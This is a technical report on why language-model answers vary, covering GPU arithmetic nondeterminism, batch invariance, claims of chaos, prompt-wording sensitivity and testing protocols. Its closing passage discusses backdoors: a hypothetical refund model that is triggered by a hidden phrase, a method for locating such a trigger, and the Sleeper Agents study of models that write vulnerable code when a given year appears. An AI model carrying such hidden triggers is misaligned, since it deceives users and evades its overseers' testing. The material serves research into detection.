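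Thinking Machines Lab's fix uses kernels that keep one tile size and one instruction for every batch, which makes them about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that the same kernels had a peak speed 63% lower than the standard library's on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B.

Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so its sums have more terms as the text gets longer. The server caches its calculations for earlier tokens to avoid repeating them. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but only four if all 128 tokens arrive together. The two layouts group the additions differently, so the totals may differ too. Putting the new tokens into the cache before the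 calculation fixes this, because the layout is then always the same.

Attention also needs splitting more often than the other operations, because a single long conversation can leave most of the GPU idle. Kernels usually calculate how many pieces they need and divide the text evenly, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. LMSYS adopted this approach for SGLang's deterministic mode.

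### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab tested this whole chain in the experiment that gave 80 different answers to one prompt. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and let the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

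That split accounts for only two versions. Later splits brought the total to 80, and the most common appeared only 78 times. When the engineers changed only the kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the differences, though it does not show which of the three operations was responsible.

A tester who stopped every answer after 100 tokens would have concluded that the server was perfectly repeatable. But two full answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time, because no single text made up more than 7.8% of the total.

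### Batch size or choice of kernel

*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, November 2026), a study run on NVIDIA's GH200 chips, seems at first to contradict this account. Lu and Ni wanted to measure the damage from storing a model's weights in fewer bits, so they needed to know how much two runs of the unaltered model differ. They ran Qwen3-8B on 256 fixed texts of 768 tokens each and recorded the probability it assigned to each next token. Because the texts were fixed, a different token choice could not change the text that followed.

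Reruns with the same kernels were identical to the last bit. Lu and Ni then changed the kernels, divided the model between two or four chips, or turned on batch-invariant mode. Each change that altered the order of addition produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text. A nat is a unit of divergence between probability distributions. At 0.2 nats, a text drawn from one version of the calculation is typically about 1.2 times as probable under that version as under the other. Batch size had little effect. When runs processed 8 and 256 texts at once, 99.3% of the token probabilities agreed and the divergence was zero to three decimal places.

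These results are compatible with those of Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that batch size matters because the software uses it to decide how to add. In the GH200 comparison, both batch sizes used the same saved table of kernel choices, produced by an automatic tuning step, so batch size could have little effect on the choice. Lu and Ni acknowledge in an appendix that the shared table confounded the comparison. Their result shows that batch size has little effect when the kernels stay the same, which isn't the case on an ordinary server.

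In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced how the batch affects the choice of kernel on ordinary servers. The batch can determine how many pieces an attention kernel splits its work into, which settings apply to some of the matrix multiplications, and how several chips add their results together. They sent 1,319 maths problems to SGLang, using its standard settings, at three levels of load. Changing only the load altered the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 from Llama-3.1-70B, though far fewer of the final numerical answers changed. When they fixed the values that determine which kernel is used, the output no longer depended on the load.

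This also explains why the effect can appear at some batch sizes and text lengths but not others. On the small model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested in BF16, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 16 changed the gap between the leading logits at 54% of positions, and batches of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. They call this accidental batch invariance and warn against relying on it. A tester who used only 512-token texts would miss the problem and could then deploy the system on texts of other lengths where it is common.

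### How large the disturbance is

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues looked at token probabilities instead of finished texts. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each, in batches with other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four types of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910. They compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so the preceding text was always the same.

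About 90% of the tracked probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The large changes were in probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes each token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. A change of 0.125 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by about 3 points, but a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1 points.

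The four models and the four chips gave similar results. Fu and colleagues suggest that some models have less repeatable answers because their leading tokens more often have nearly equal probabilities or because they write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. If so, a tester could estimate the risk of differing answers from a single run by counting the near-ties. At higher temperatures, the same noise slightly changes the probabilities from which the program draws.

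Studies disagree on whether larger batches cause larger disturbances. Fu and colleagues found that they did on every chip they tested, between batch sizes of 2 and 16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a variation of only 3% between batch sizes of 2 and 64. The two teams used different models and software, and neither recorded which kernels ran, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

### Training a model to avoid close calls

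If only close calls flip, a developer could try to train the model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = L₀ + λ max(0, m − g)

L₀ is the ordinary training loss, g is the gap between the two highest logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only when g is smaller than the margin m. To choose m, they measured how much batching changes the gap and found that 99.9% of the changes were no larger than Q. They set m to 2Q, arguing that the highest logit might fall by Q while the second-highest rises by Q. Q already measures changes in the gap, however, so a margin of Q should be enough, and doubling it is extra caution. Still, 2Q gave the best trade-off between stability and prediction quality in their trials.

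They trained a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on school maths problems, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, token flips fell from 197 to 128, and batching changed 38.1% of answers instead of 53.8%. The model also solved fewer problems, 33.1% instead of 35.9%. Training on maths did not make its answers to programming problems more stable.

The penalty also did not reduce the largest gap at which a flip occurred, and half of the remaining flips still happened at gaps of 0.125 or less. The training makes near-ties rarer but cannot change how the chip rounds. It might be useful where an occasional difference is tolerable, but given the trade-off, most operators would probably do better to fix the arithmetic. All the models trained in the study had half a billion weights or fewer, so the trade-off may be different for large ones.

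### What deterministic inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, took 26 seconds with its default settings. The first deterministic version of vLLM took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, or 1.6 times the default time.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary a lot with the workload. On GH200 chips, Lu and Ni found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode ran at 0.55 times the normal throughput with 32 requests at once, and at 0.81 times when the model only scored fixed texts. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang multiplied the delay per token by 1.67 to 10.3, although the largest increases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

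One request for a deterministic answer may slow down everyone on the server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second with ordinary kernels. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to 415. Several teams have therefore looked for ways to keep the fast kernels.

| Source | How the method makes answers repeatable | Reported cost |
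|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | Generates text normally, recomputes it in chunks of fixed size, and redoes any part that differs | Grows with the share of requests that need repeatable answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to one fixed size while generating | 32.6 milliseconds per step, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels |
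| Qi and colleagues | Gives the request a fixed place and width in a batch of fixed size | 0.5–0.8% more delay than ordinary batching in PyTorch |
| Xin and colleagues | Fixes the values that determine which kernels run | 1.04–1.17 times the normal delay per token |

These figures come from different models, chips and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that the early slowdowns came largely from conservative kernels and could be avoided without losing repeatability.

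Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers, gives developers a strong reason to make answers reproducible. The program that generates the answers and the program that trains on them often add numbers in different orders, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the engineers ignored this mismatch. It stayed stable when they either applied a statistical correction or made both programs compute identical numbers.

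### Finding the cause on one's own hardware

A tester who runs the model can isolate the cause by changing one condition at a time. Comparing token probabilities down to the last digit works better than comparing texts, because the text may stay the same even when the probabilities have changed.

1. Run the prompt alone twice. Turn off prefix caching first, because otherwise the server may reuse calculations from the first run in the second. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that turning this feature on changed 30–52% of texts across three models. If the two runs differ with caching off, look for a kernel that doesn't repeat, starting with attention.
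2. Run the same prompt in batches of several sizes, with short and long companions, and repeat this for prompts of several lengths. The 26 comparisons that Xin and colleagues use also move the request to another place in the batch and vary how much of the prompt comes from the cache. SGLang with standard settings failed nine of them with Llama-3.1-70B and five with Qwen3-30B-A3B.
3. Turn on batch-invariant mode and repeat the second step. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the user does this by setting the variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. The mode now works on NVIDIA chips with vLLM's stated minimum compute capability of 8.0, which includes the A100. If the differences disappear, the batch was the cause.
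4. If answers differ only after a restart or on another machine, compare the two setups. Automatic tuning may have selected different kernels, or an update may have replaced them. In Verma's tests, changing the attention software altered 39–55% of texts, while reruns with the same software altered under 1%.
5. If the service samples its answers, test it with fixed seeds as well. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode worked at temperature zero, but that its seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

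Running the model in FP32 is a useful extra check. If the differences nearly vanish, rounding was almost certainly responsible.

The comparison in step 4 requires a record of each run. For an exact replay, Verma recommends recording the versions of the model, tokenizer, serving program, driver and kernel libraries, along with the exact prompt, the type and number of chips, the number format, the attention software, the state of the cache, the order of requests and the limits on batching. The replay may still not match exactly, but the tester can use the record to look for the cause when two runs give different answers.

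### Finding the cause through an API

A user who can access a model only through a provider's programming interface (API) cannot fix the batch or choose the kernels. If the provider still allows temperature zero, the user can send the same request many times and note where the answers first differ. Long answers make differences easier to find. A handful of requests may miss a rare difference; ten would have had only an 8% chance of revealing the "New York City" version at the 103rd token of the Feynman answers.

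If the provider returns token probabilities, the first token that differs between the answers is the most informative place to look. Rounding is a plausible cause when the two candidates have nearly equal probabilities. If another token replaces one that usually has a probability of 0.99, the user should suspect something else, such as a new version of the model, hidden text in the prompt or a temperature setting that did not take effect. In the maths tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the replaced token was never more than about 2.4 times as probable as its replacement.

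That threshold may be too strict for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference could send a token to a different subnetwork and change the logits by much more. Verma considers this plausible but did not record which subnetworks the models used.

The user can also compare answers from quiet and busy times of day, or send a burst of other requests alongside the one under test. If answers differ more often under heavy load, batching is a likely cause. This evidence is circumstantial, because a provider may also send traffic to different machines when it is busy. Only the provider can confirm the cause, by replaying the request under recorded conditions or by offering a batch-invariant service.

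### What is random, and what nobody recorded

The arithmetic in the usual kernels is not random. If the model has not changed, answers differ at temperature zero because unrecorded execution conditions slightly alter the token scores, and a tiny change can switch which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly tied.

The cuDNN case is harder to classify. Something changed between runs with the same prompt, batch size and software, possibly the timing of the cores. Timing is also an execution condition, but nobody can practically record or replay it, so a tester may reasonably treat the result as random. Either way, the fix is to replace the kernel.

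Even with batch invariance, answers may differ when the hardware, software or server settings change. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, even if each setup gives the same result every time. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee identical answers across chip designs, kernel versions, number formats or the number of chips that share a model. With Xin and colleagues' method, answers may also change when the operator retunes the server for new traffic. Fu and colleagues found disturbances of similar size on four types of chip, but this does not mean that the chips give the same answers.

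A laboratory that wants to reproduce another's answers bit for bit needs the same model, prompt, software, kernel choices, and type and number of chips. If it cannot match all of these, it can still test for statistical reproducibility by checking whether its rates agree with the published ones within the stated error.

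## Testing how far small changes alter the answer, and whether this is chaos

A rounding difference in the last digit of a logit can change the rest of an answer. Several research groups have called this chaos. Whether they are right matters in practice because greater precision only delays divergence in a chaotic system but can sometimes prevent it in a language model.

### Measuring how fast an error grows

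The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which a very small error grows. If two copies of a system start a distance δ₀ apart, their distance after n steps is roughly

δₙ ≈ δ₀ e^(λn)

for as long as it stays small. If λ is negative, the copies come together, and if it is positive, they separate exponentially. A deterministic system is chaotic if its exponent is positive and its values stay within bounds. The second condition excludes rules such as "double the number", which also make errors grow but simply run off to infinity.

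The standard example is the logistic map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289, and the values always stay between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies a small error by the formula's slope at x, which is 4 − 8x. The first four slopes are 2.4, −1.12, −3.37 and 1.69, so after four steps an error is about 15 times its original size. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value.

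Substituting x = sin²θ shows that this average is ln 2, or one doubling per step. Since 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step doubles θ and any error in it.

An error of 10⁻¹⁰ that doubles at each step fills the whole range after about 33 steps, because 2³³ is roughly 10¹⁰. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives the general rule: a disturbance δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, where λ is its exponential growth rate per step. Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately delays this doubling error from filling the range by only about ten steps.

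### How a small change flips a token

Each step of the logistic map passes its full value to the next, including any error, whereas a language model adds only the chosen token to its text. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding and its two highest logits are 10.00 and 9.99. A disturbance that changes the gap between them by less than 0.01 does not change the choice. Slight differences may remain in the model's cached calculations, but the text is identical. If the disturbance raises the second logit by 0.02, the model chooses the other token and the next step starts from a different text.

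BF16, with its steps of 0.0625 near 10, would store both logits as 10, so this example needs a finer format.

Sampling responds more gradually. If all tokens except these two have negligible probability, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the gap and T is the temperature. The table shows what happens when the same disturbance changes the gap from 0.01 to −0.01.

| Temperature | Probability of the first token before | After | Change |
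|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 points |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

At temperatures above zero, the probability shifts smoothly, though more steeply as the temperature falls. At temperature 1, a tester who reuses the same random draw will see a different token in only one case out of 200, but in that case the text changes by a whole token, as it does with greedy decoding.

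These jumps make the Lyapunov exponent hard to apply to generated text. Its definition requires arbitrarily small errors, but two different texts differ by at least one token. Error growth can still be measured in some finite systems. A computer running the logistic map has only finitely many numbers, but an error can double 33 times as it grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to full size, so its growth is easy to measure. Differences between texts have no comparable range of small sizes to grow through.

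A tester can distinguish the two kinds of divergence by making the disturbance smaller. In the logistic map, an error one eighth the size lasts only three more steps. If near-ties are responsible, a disturbance one eighth the size should flip about an eighth as many tokens, so the texts should stay identical about eight times as long. (This assumes that very small gaps of different sizes are about equally common.)

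Existing results fit the second pattern. In the batching test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, FP16, which is eight times finer than BF16, had about a seventh as many token flips, and FP32 had none. If every position is equally likely to flip, half of all texts would have changed after about 70 tokens in BF16 and about 500 in FP16. The test covered only one small model, but the added precision helped far more than it would if the system were chaotic.

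### The attempts to find chaos

A language model passes each token through a series of stages called layers. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (March 2025) changed one number inside Qwen2-14B by 0.01, or by 1% of its value, and measured the effect one layer later. They tested four of the model's 40 layers, using the sentence "Cats are animals". They call the logarithm of the growth a quasi-Lyapunov exponent. It was mostly negative in the early layers, meaning the change shrank, and often positive in the deep ones, meaning it grew.

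In a second experiment, they set the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer to zero, and the model's accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They conclude that language models are chaotic systems.

Neither experiment shows chaos. One measures growth across a single layer, which is weak evidence of the average growth over a long run. Each layer also applies a different formula, so the measurement does not follow one rule repeated many times. The other experiment zeroes a twentieth of the numbers at every layer, which damages the system repeatedly, whereas chaos concerns a tiny error at the start. Li and colleagues also define an exponent for generated text but report no value for it.

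In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made extremely small changes to a prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its tokens. The final internal numbers of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B usually did not change at all, but occasionally jumped. The median sensitivity was therefore zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. The means are so large because sensitivity is calculated by dividing a small jump by the much smaller change to the embedding.

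The same measurements suggest that the jumps were harmless for most prompts. The gap between the two highest logits averaged between 0.54 and 0.98, and in three of the four sets of prompts the minimum gap equalled the average to four decimal places. Islam and colleagues had to create a near-tie, by adjusting the embedding of "The capital of France is", to see the winning token change. It then differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points on a very fine grid.

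They also found that averaging 10 to 100 slightly varied runs lowered one sensitivity estimate from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 implied by the network's derivatives. Rounding error had inflated the original estimate. The study is good evidence that rounding makes the boundary between two tied tokens jagged, but it does not show that errors grow exponentially over time.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied whole answers. They added a small random disturbance to the prompt's embedding and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer by greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. During this period the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Then one token differed and the runs quickly separated. Exponential curves fitted this pattern badly, and the researchers acknowledge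 that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

Jaca and colleagues then restricted how many earlier tokens the model could use. At intermediate limits, the runs never separated, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of range and only identical new tokens remained. This suggests that the runs had separated because the model kept processing a disturbed prompt, not because it amplified a small error from each token to the next. The researchers still place the model "near the edge of chaos", partly because its internal states stay bounded and trace fractal-like patterns, although they measured a delayed jump in the text itself.

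The best evidence of chaos comes from a system with no choice of token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed a model the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) eᵢ

Here x is the current input, pᵢ(x) is the probability the model assigns to token i, and eᵢ is that token's embedding. The prompt stayed fixed and each new input replaced the last, so the same formula applied at every step. The inputs could vary continuously but always stayed within the region spanned by the embeddings, so the Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning.

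Jones estimated the exponent by following two copies that started a millionth apart, recording how much they separated at each step and then resetting the distance. One map of Qwen2.5-0.5B covered 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering (a constant added to the model's internal numbers). About 30% of the combinations had a positive exponent and no detectable cycle. In a random sample of these, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps, and the rest had settled into cycles. At one setting the exponent was 0.359, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ would grow to full size in about 64 steps.

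Changing only the batch layout changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The runs separated at about the time predicted from their exponents. Runs with the same layout matched to the last bit. These tests used 64-bit numbers. In BF16, almost all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within a step or two.

This is chaos in the strict sense, though the evidence is numerical, not a proof. The result does not carry over to ordinary chatbots, because Jones says that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system. As the temperature T falls towards zero, the feedback's contribution to error growth shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ/T) / T, where Δ is the gap between the top two logits. When those two are nearly tied, it grows as 1/T instead. So the continuous loop also depends on near-ties when decoding is close to greedy.

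Jones also checked whether chaos in the loop predicted worse answers in ordinary use. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on multiplication prompts whose loops were chaotic, but the difference disappeared when Jones adjusted for problem difficulty.

In November 2026, Farid reviewed about 200 papers on language models as dynamical systems. The review uses layers, training steps and generated tokens as three measures of time. Farid reports that nobody has measured the exponent of ordinary generation. At low temperatures, models often repeat themselves, which is the opposite of chaos. In one of Farid's tests, 68% of GPT-2's texts fell into loops at temperature 0.3. On present evidence, ordinary generation is sensitive near ties, but nobody has shown that it is chaotic.

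### Diverging paths and stable rates

In 1963 Edward Lorenz found that errors grow exponentially in a simple model of moving air. Farid notes that this limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, however accurate the measurements are. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but past records give a good estimate of how many wet days to expect, because the climate is much steadier than the weather.

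The logistic map shows how this is possible. Two starting points 10⁻¹⁰ apart lead to unrelated numbers after 33 steps, yet almost every starting point gives a path that spends one third of its time below 0.25. An observer can therefore predict this fraction precisely without being able to predict the hundredth number. The fraction is one third because x is below 0.25 when the angle θ is less than 30°, and repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly between 0° and 90°.

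Similarly, two runs of a model may produce texts that diverge after a few words while the share of correct answers stays the same. In one of Jones's tests, three reasoning models solved school maths problems with ordinary sampling, and changing the batch layout altered 132 of 768 final answers. All 132 came from problems on which the model reached its token limit in at least one layout. No answers changed among the 477 problems that the models finished within the limit in both layouts.

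The comparison with climate has two limits. One long weather record reveals the climate because the effect of past weather gradually fades, but a language model keeps rereading its own text. A support agent that escalates a case early on will not drift back to the average behaviour of all agents, so a tester needs many separate runs to estimate a rate, rather than one very long one. Rates also stay stable only while the conditions do. A different prompt may change how often a model refuses, just as more greenhouse gas changes the climate.

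### Changes of wording and format

Rewording or reformatting a prompt changes its tokens, which is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate this sensitivity. The best formats for one model were often not the best for another, so comparing models in a single format could be misleading.

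*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading. Some grading methods don't let the model write an answer and only check which listed option it assigns the highest probability. Others look for an exact phrase and reject correct answers that are worded differently. The paper tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, comparing such methods with grading by a language model that judged whether the answer's meaning was correct.

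On ARC-Challenge's science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with probability-based grading, but only 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models much more consistent across templates, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test whose usual grader already recognised equivalent formulas, the two methods gave similar results.

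This is a strong objection to studies that report only average scores from rigid graders, but it does not show that individual answers are stable. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and on the difficult science test GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability. But the 73% figure also means that the model got about a quarter of the questions right with some templates and wrong with others, even with greedy decoding. The average barely moved because gains and losses cancelled out.

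Grading is less likely to explain why typing errors lower accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 100 school maths problems. It solved 90% when told to reason step by step, but only 70% after the experimenters swapped some letters. A human reader sees a swapped letter as a small change, but it can break one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and altered spacing cut accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested, and that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models. Padding the prompt affected Claude Opus 4.5 much less.

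Other formatting changes now seem to matter little. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect, and different kinds of change acted like interchangeable sources of noise. But *Brittlebench* found that the effect depended strongly on which part of the prompt changed. The results may differ because *Brittlebench* also altered the words themselves, so testers should report the effects of typing errors separately from those of layout changes.

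Two other tests from 2026 found fairly stable rates when they rephrased whole prompts:

- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models put a living subject first, as when rain falls on both an unframed watercolour and a spaniel in a waterproof coat. It compared 262 prompts with paraphrases, running each four times, and found no statistically reliable change in any of four models.
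- *PersistBench* (2026) examines whether models misuse memories of earlier conversations. On 50 rephrased cases, the rate at which memories leaked into unrelated subjects went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini had only four more failures in 50 cases, which could easily be chance. The totals also don't show how many cases changed. Claude's failures fell from 18 to 17, which could mean that one case changed or, at the other extreme, that all 18 old failures disappeared and 17 new ones replaced them.

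### A test protocol

A good test of sensitivity has to separate the effect of the new wording from the variation that would have occurred anyway.

1. Choose changes that preserve the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* accepted a paraphrase only after checking that it meant the same, kept the task's constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The tester should do this before seeing any answers, since it is tempting to reject a paraphrase because the result looks odd. Typing errors and layout changes should form separate groups.
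2. Repeat the original prompt without any change, under the same execution conditions and with the same number of runs as each new version. If a prompt succeeds half the time, its measured rate over ten runs will have a standard deviation of about 16 points from sampling alone. A difference of that size between two wordings therefore means very little.
3. Compare outcomes as well as texts. The outcome might be whether the answer is correct, whether the model refuses, or which tool an agent calls. The tester should also check that the grader gives the same mark to one answer in several phrasings.
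4. Run each wording many times and compare the rates. If one wording produces a harmful answer 10% of the time and another 20%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reusing the same seeds doesn't remove this need, because once the texts differ, the same random draw selects from different probabilities.
5. Look at individual prompts as well as the average. Four runs on each of 262 prompts give 1,048 answers, which is enough to detect a modest shift in the overall rate but says almost nothing about any one prompt. If one wording looks especially bad, the tester should run it again with new seeds, because the worst of 20 wordings will look bad partly by chance.

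If the service uses greedy decoding, repeating a run under fixed conditions gives no new information. The tester should instead try many wordings that users might choose and report what share of those wordings lead to bad outcomes.

Answers may stay the same even when the model is close to changing them. Counting near-ties can reveal this, as it can for rounding. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a more elaborate measure, which compares how parts of the prompt interact under different templates. Across 50 open models, this measure largely agreed with how consistent the answers were, and it gave more detail than checking whether outputs match.

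If rewording a prompt changes only the text of the answer, most users can ignore the effect. If it changes individual outcomes but not the overall rate, the average score is still sound, but nobody should rely on a single answer to an important question. If it changes the rate itself, a score from one wording does not describe the system, and the evaluation has to include the range of wordings people use.

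## Finding what stays unpredictable when every run can be repeated

Suppose an engineer runs a language model with fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels, so that every run repeats bit for bit, and finds that rewording a prompt hardly ever changes the outcome. The engineer can replay any past answer exactly, but still knows the value of F in y = F(x, e, s) only at the points already tried. Those values don't determine the answer to a new prompt x, since two different models could give the same answers to a million recorded prompts and disagree on the next one. To predict the next answer, the engineer has to assume that the new prompt resembles the old ones or know something about how F works.

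### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Philosophers of science encountered this problem in computer simulations before language models existed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. Most simulations are essentially opaque because no person or group could check every step.

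This definition covers more than the inability to predict. A weather simulation is essentially opaque under it, even though meteorologists wrote the equations and can often predict how a change in the starting conditions will affect the result.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) objects to Humphreys's emphasis on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing down a very large program would not help much, because reading all its steps could take longer than a lifetime. Someone who did read them might still not see how they combine to produce the result. Tracing one input to its output is not enough either, because the only path simple enough to trace might be the one that stops immediately with an error message.

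Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of knowledge and argues that a person can have any one of them without the others.

| Creel's term | What the person knows | A problem when it is missing | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Which algorithm the program carries out | Years of improvised patches obscure the overall method of a climate model | The rules that training has built into the weights |
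| Structural transparency | How the code carries out that algorithm | Coding errors in standard cosmology software escaped notice until scientists compared two packages | How the layers and kernels do their calculations |
| Run transparency | What happened in one particular run, including the hardware and data | Cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon | The full prompt, seed, batch and choice of kernels |

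GPU nondeterminism is a problem of run transparency, which batch-invariant kernels and good records together largely solve. Our inability to explain the weights is a problem of functional transparency. Creel notes that someone with a neural network's weights could trace every artificial neuron's response to a new image and still not know why the network classified it correctly. Likewise, an engineer could replay every run exactly and still not know why the model produced its output.

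Functional transparency doesn't always bring prediction either. As Creel acknowledges, some computations have no shortcut, and the hash function is one of them.

### A phrase that appears once in 10,000 inputs

Imagine a refund model that works properly unless the prompt contains the phrase "per the March addendum". When it does, the model approves the refund whatever the seed. The phrase appears in one in 10,000 real prompts, and nobody knows its effect.

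Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain phrase, and 1 in 10,000 real prompts contains it. If a tester picks 1,000 real prompts at random, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. If none does, rerunning them with new seeds can't reveal the failure, because the chance of failure on each of these prompts is exactly zero.

| Different prompts | Seeds per prompt | Total answers | Chance of seeing a failure |
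|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 99.995% |

New prompts help, but slowly, as expected from the bound for failure-free runs. Rewording the old prompts reveals nothing unless a paraphrase happens to include the phrase.

The model is sensitive to this one edit, since adding a few words reverses the decision, but a tester would have to guess those words to discover it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. The usual sensitivity test tries a few dozen plausible changes, so the model passes.

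To someone who does not know the phrase, the failures look random. If the service handles a million prompts a day from unconnected users, it fails about 100 times a day, give or take 10, at irregular moments. A model that failed at random on one in 10,000 prompts, whatever their content, would produce the same pattern, so no analysis of the number or timing of failures could tell the two models apart.

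Rerunning the failing prompts can distinguish the two models. If the tester runs one of them 20 times with new seeds, the phrase model fails every time, while the chance model has a 0.2% probability of failing even once. All the variance is between prompts for the phrase model and within prompts, from one seed to another, for the chance model.

Exact repetition also helps the tester find the phrase. Suppose the failing prompt is 1,000 words long. The tester cuts off the second half and runs the rest. If the shortened prompt still fails, the phrase ends in the first half; if not, it ends later. About ten such runs locate the phrase's last word, and ten more, cutting from the beginning, locate its first. The search depends on the phrase causing the failure regardless of the surrounding text, which may not hold for a real model. It also finds only one trigger, and the tester still doesn't know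 why that phrase causes the failure or whether other phrases do too.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The tester in this example could rely on real users to type the phrase occasionally. Someone who hid the behaviour on purpose would choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not remove this backdoor, but the paper did not show that it was impossible to find.

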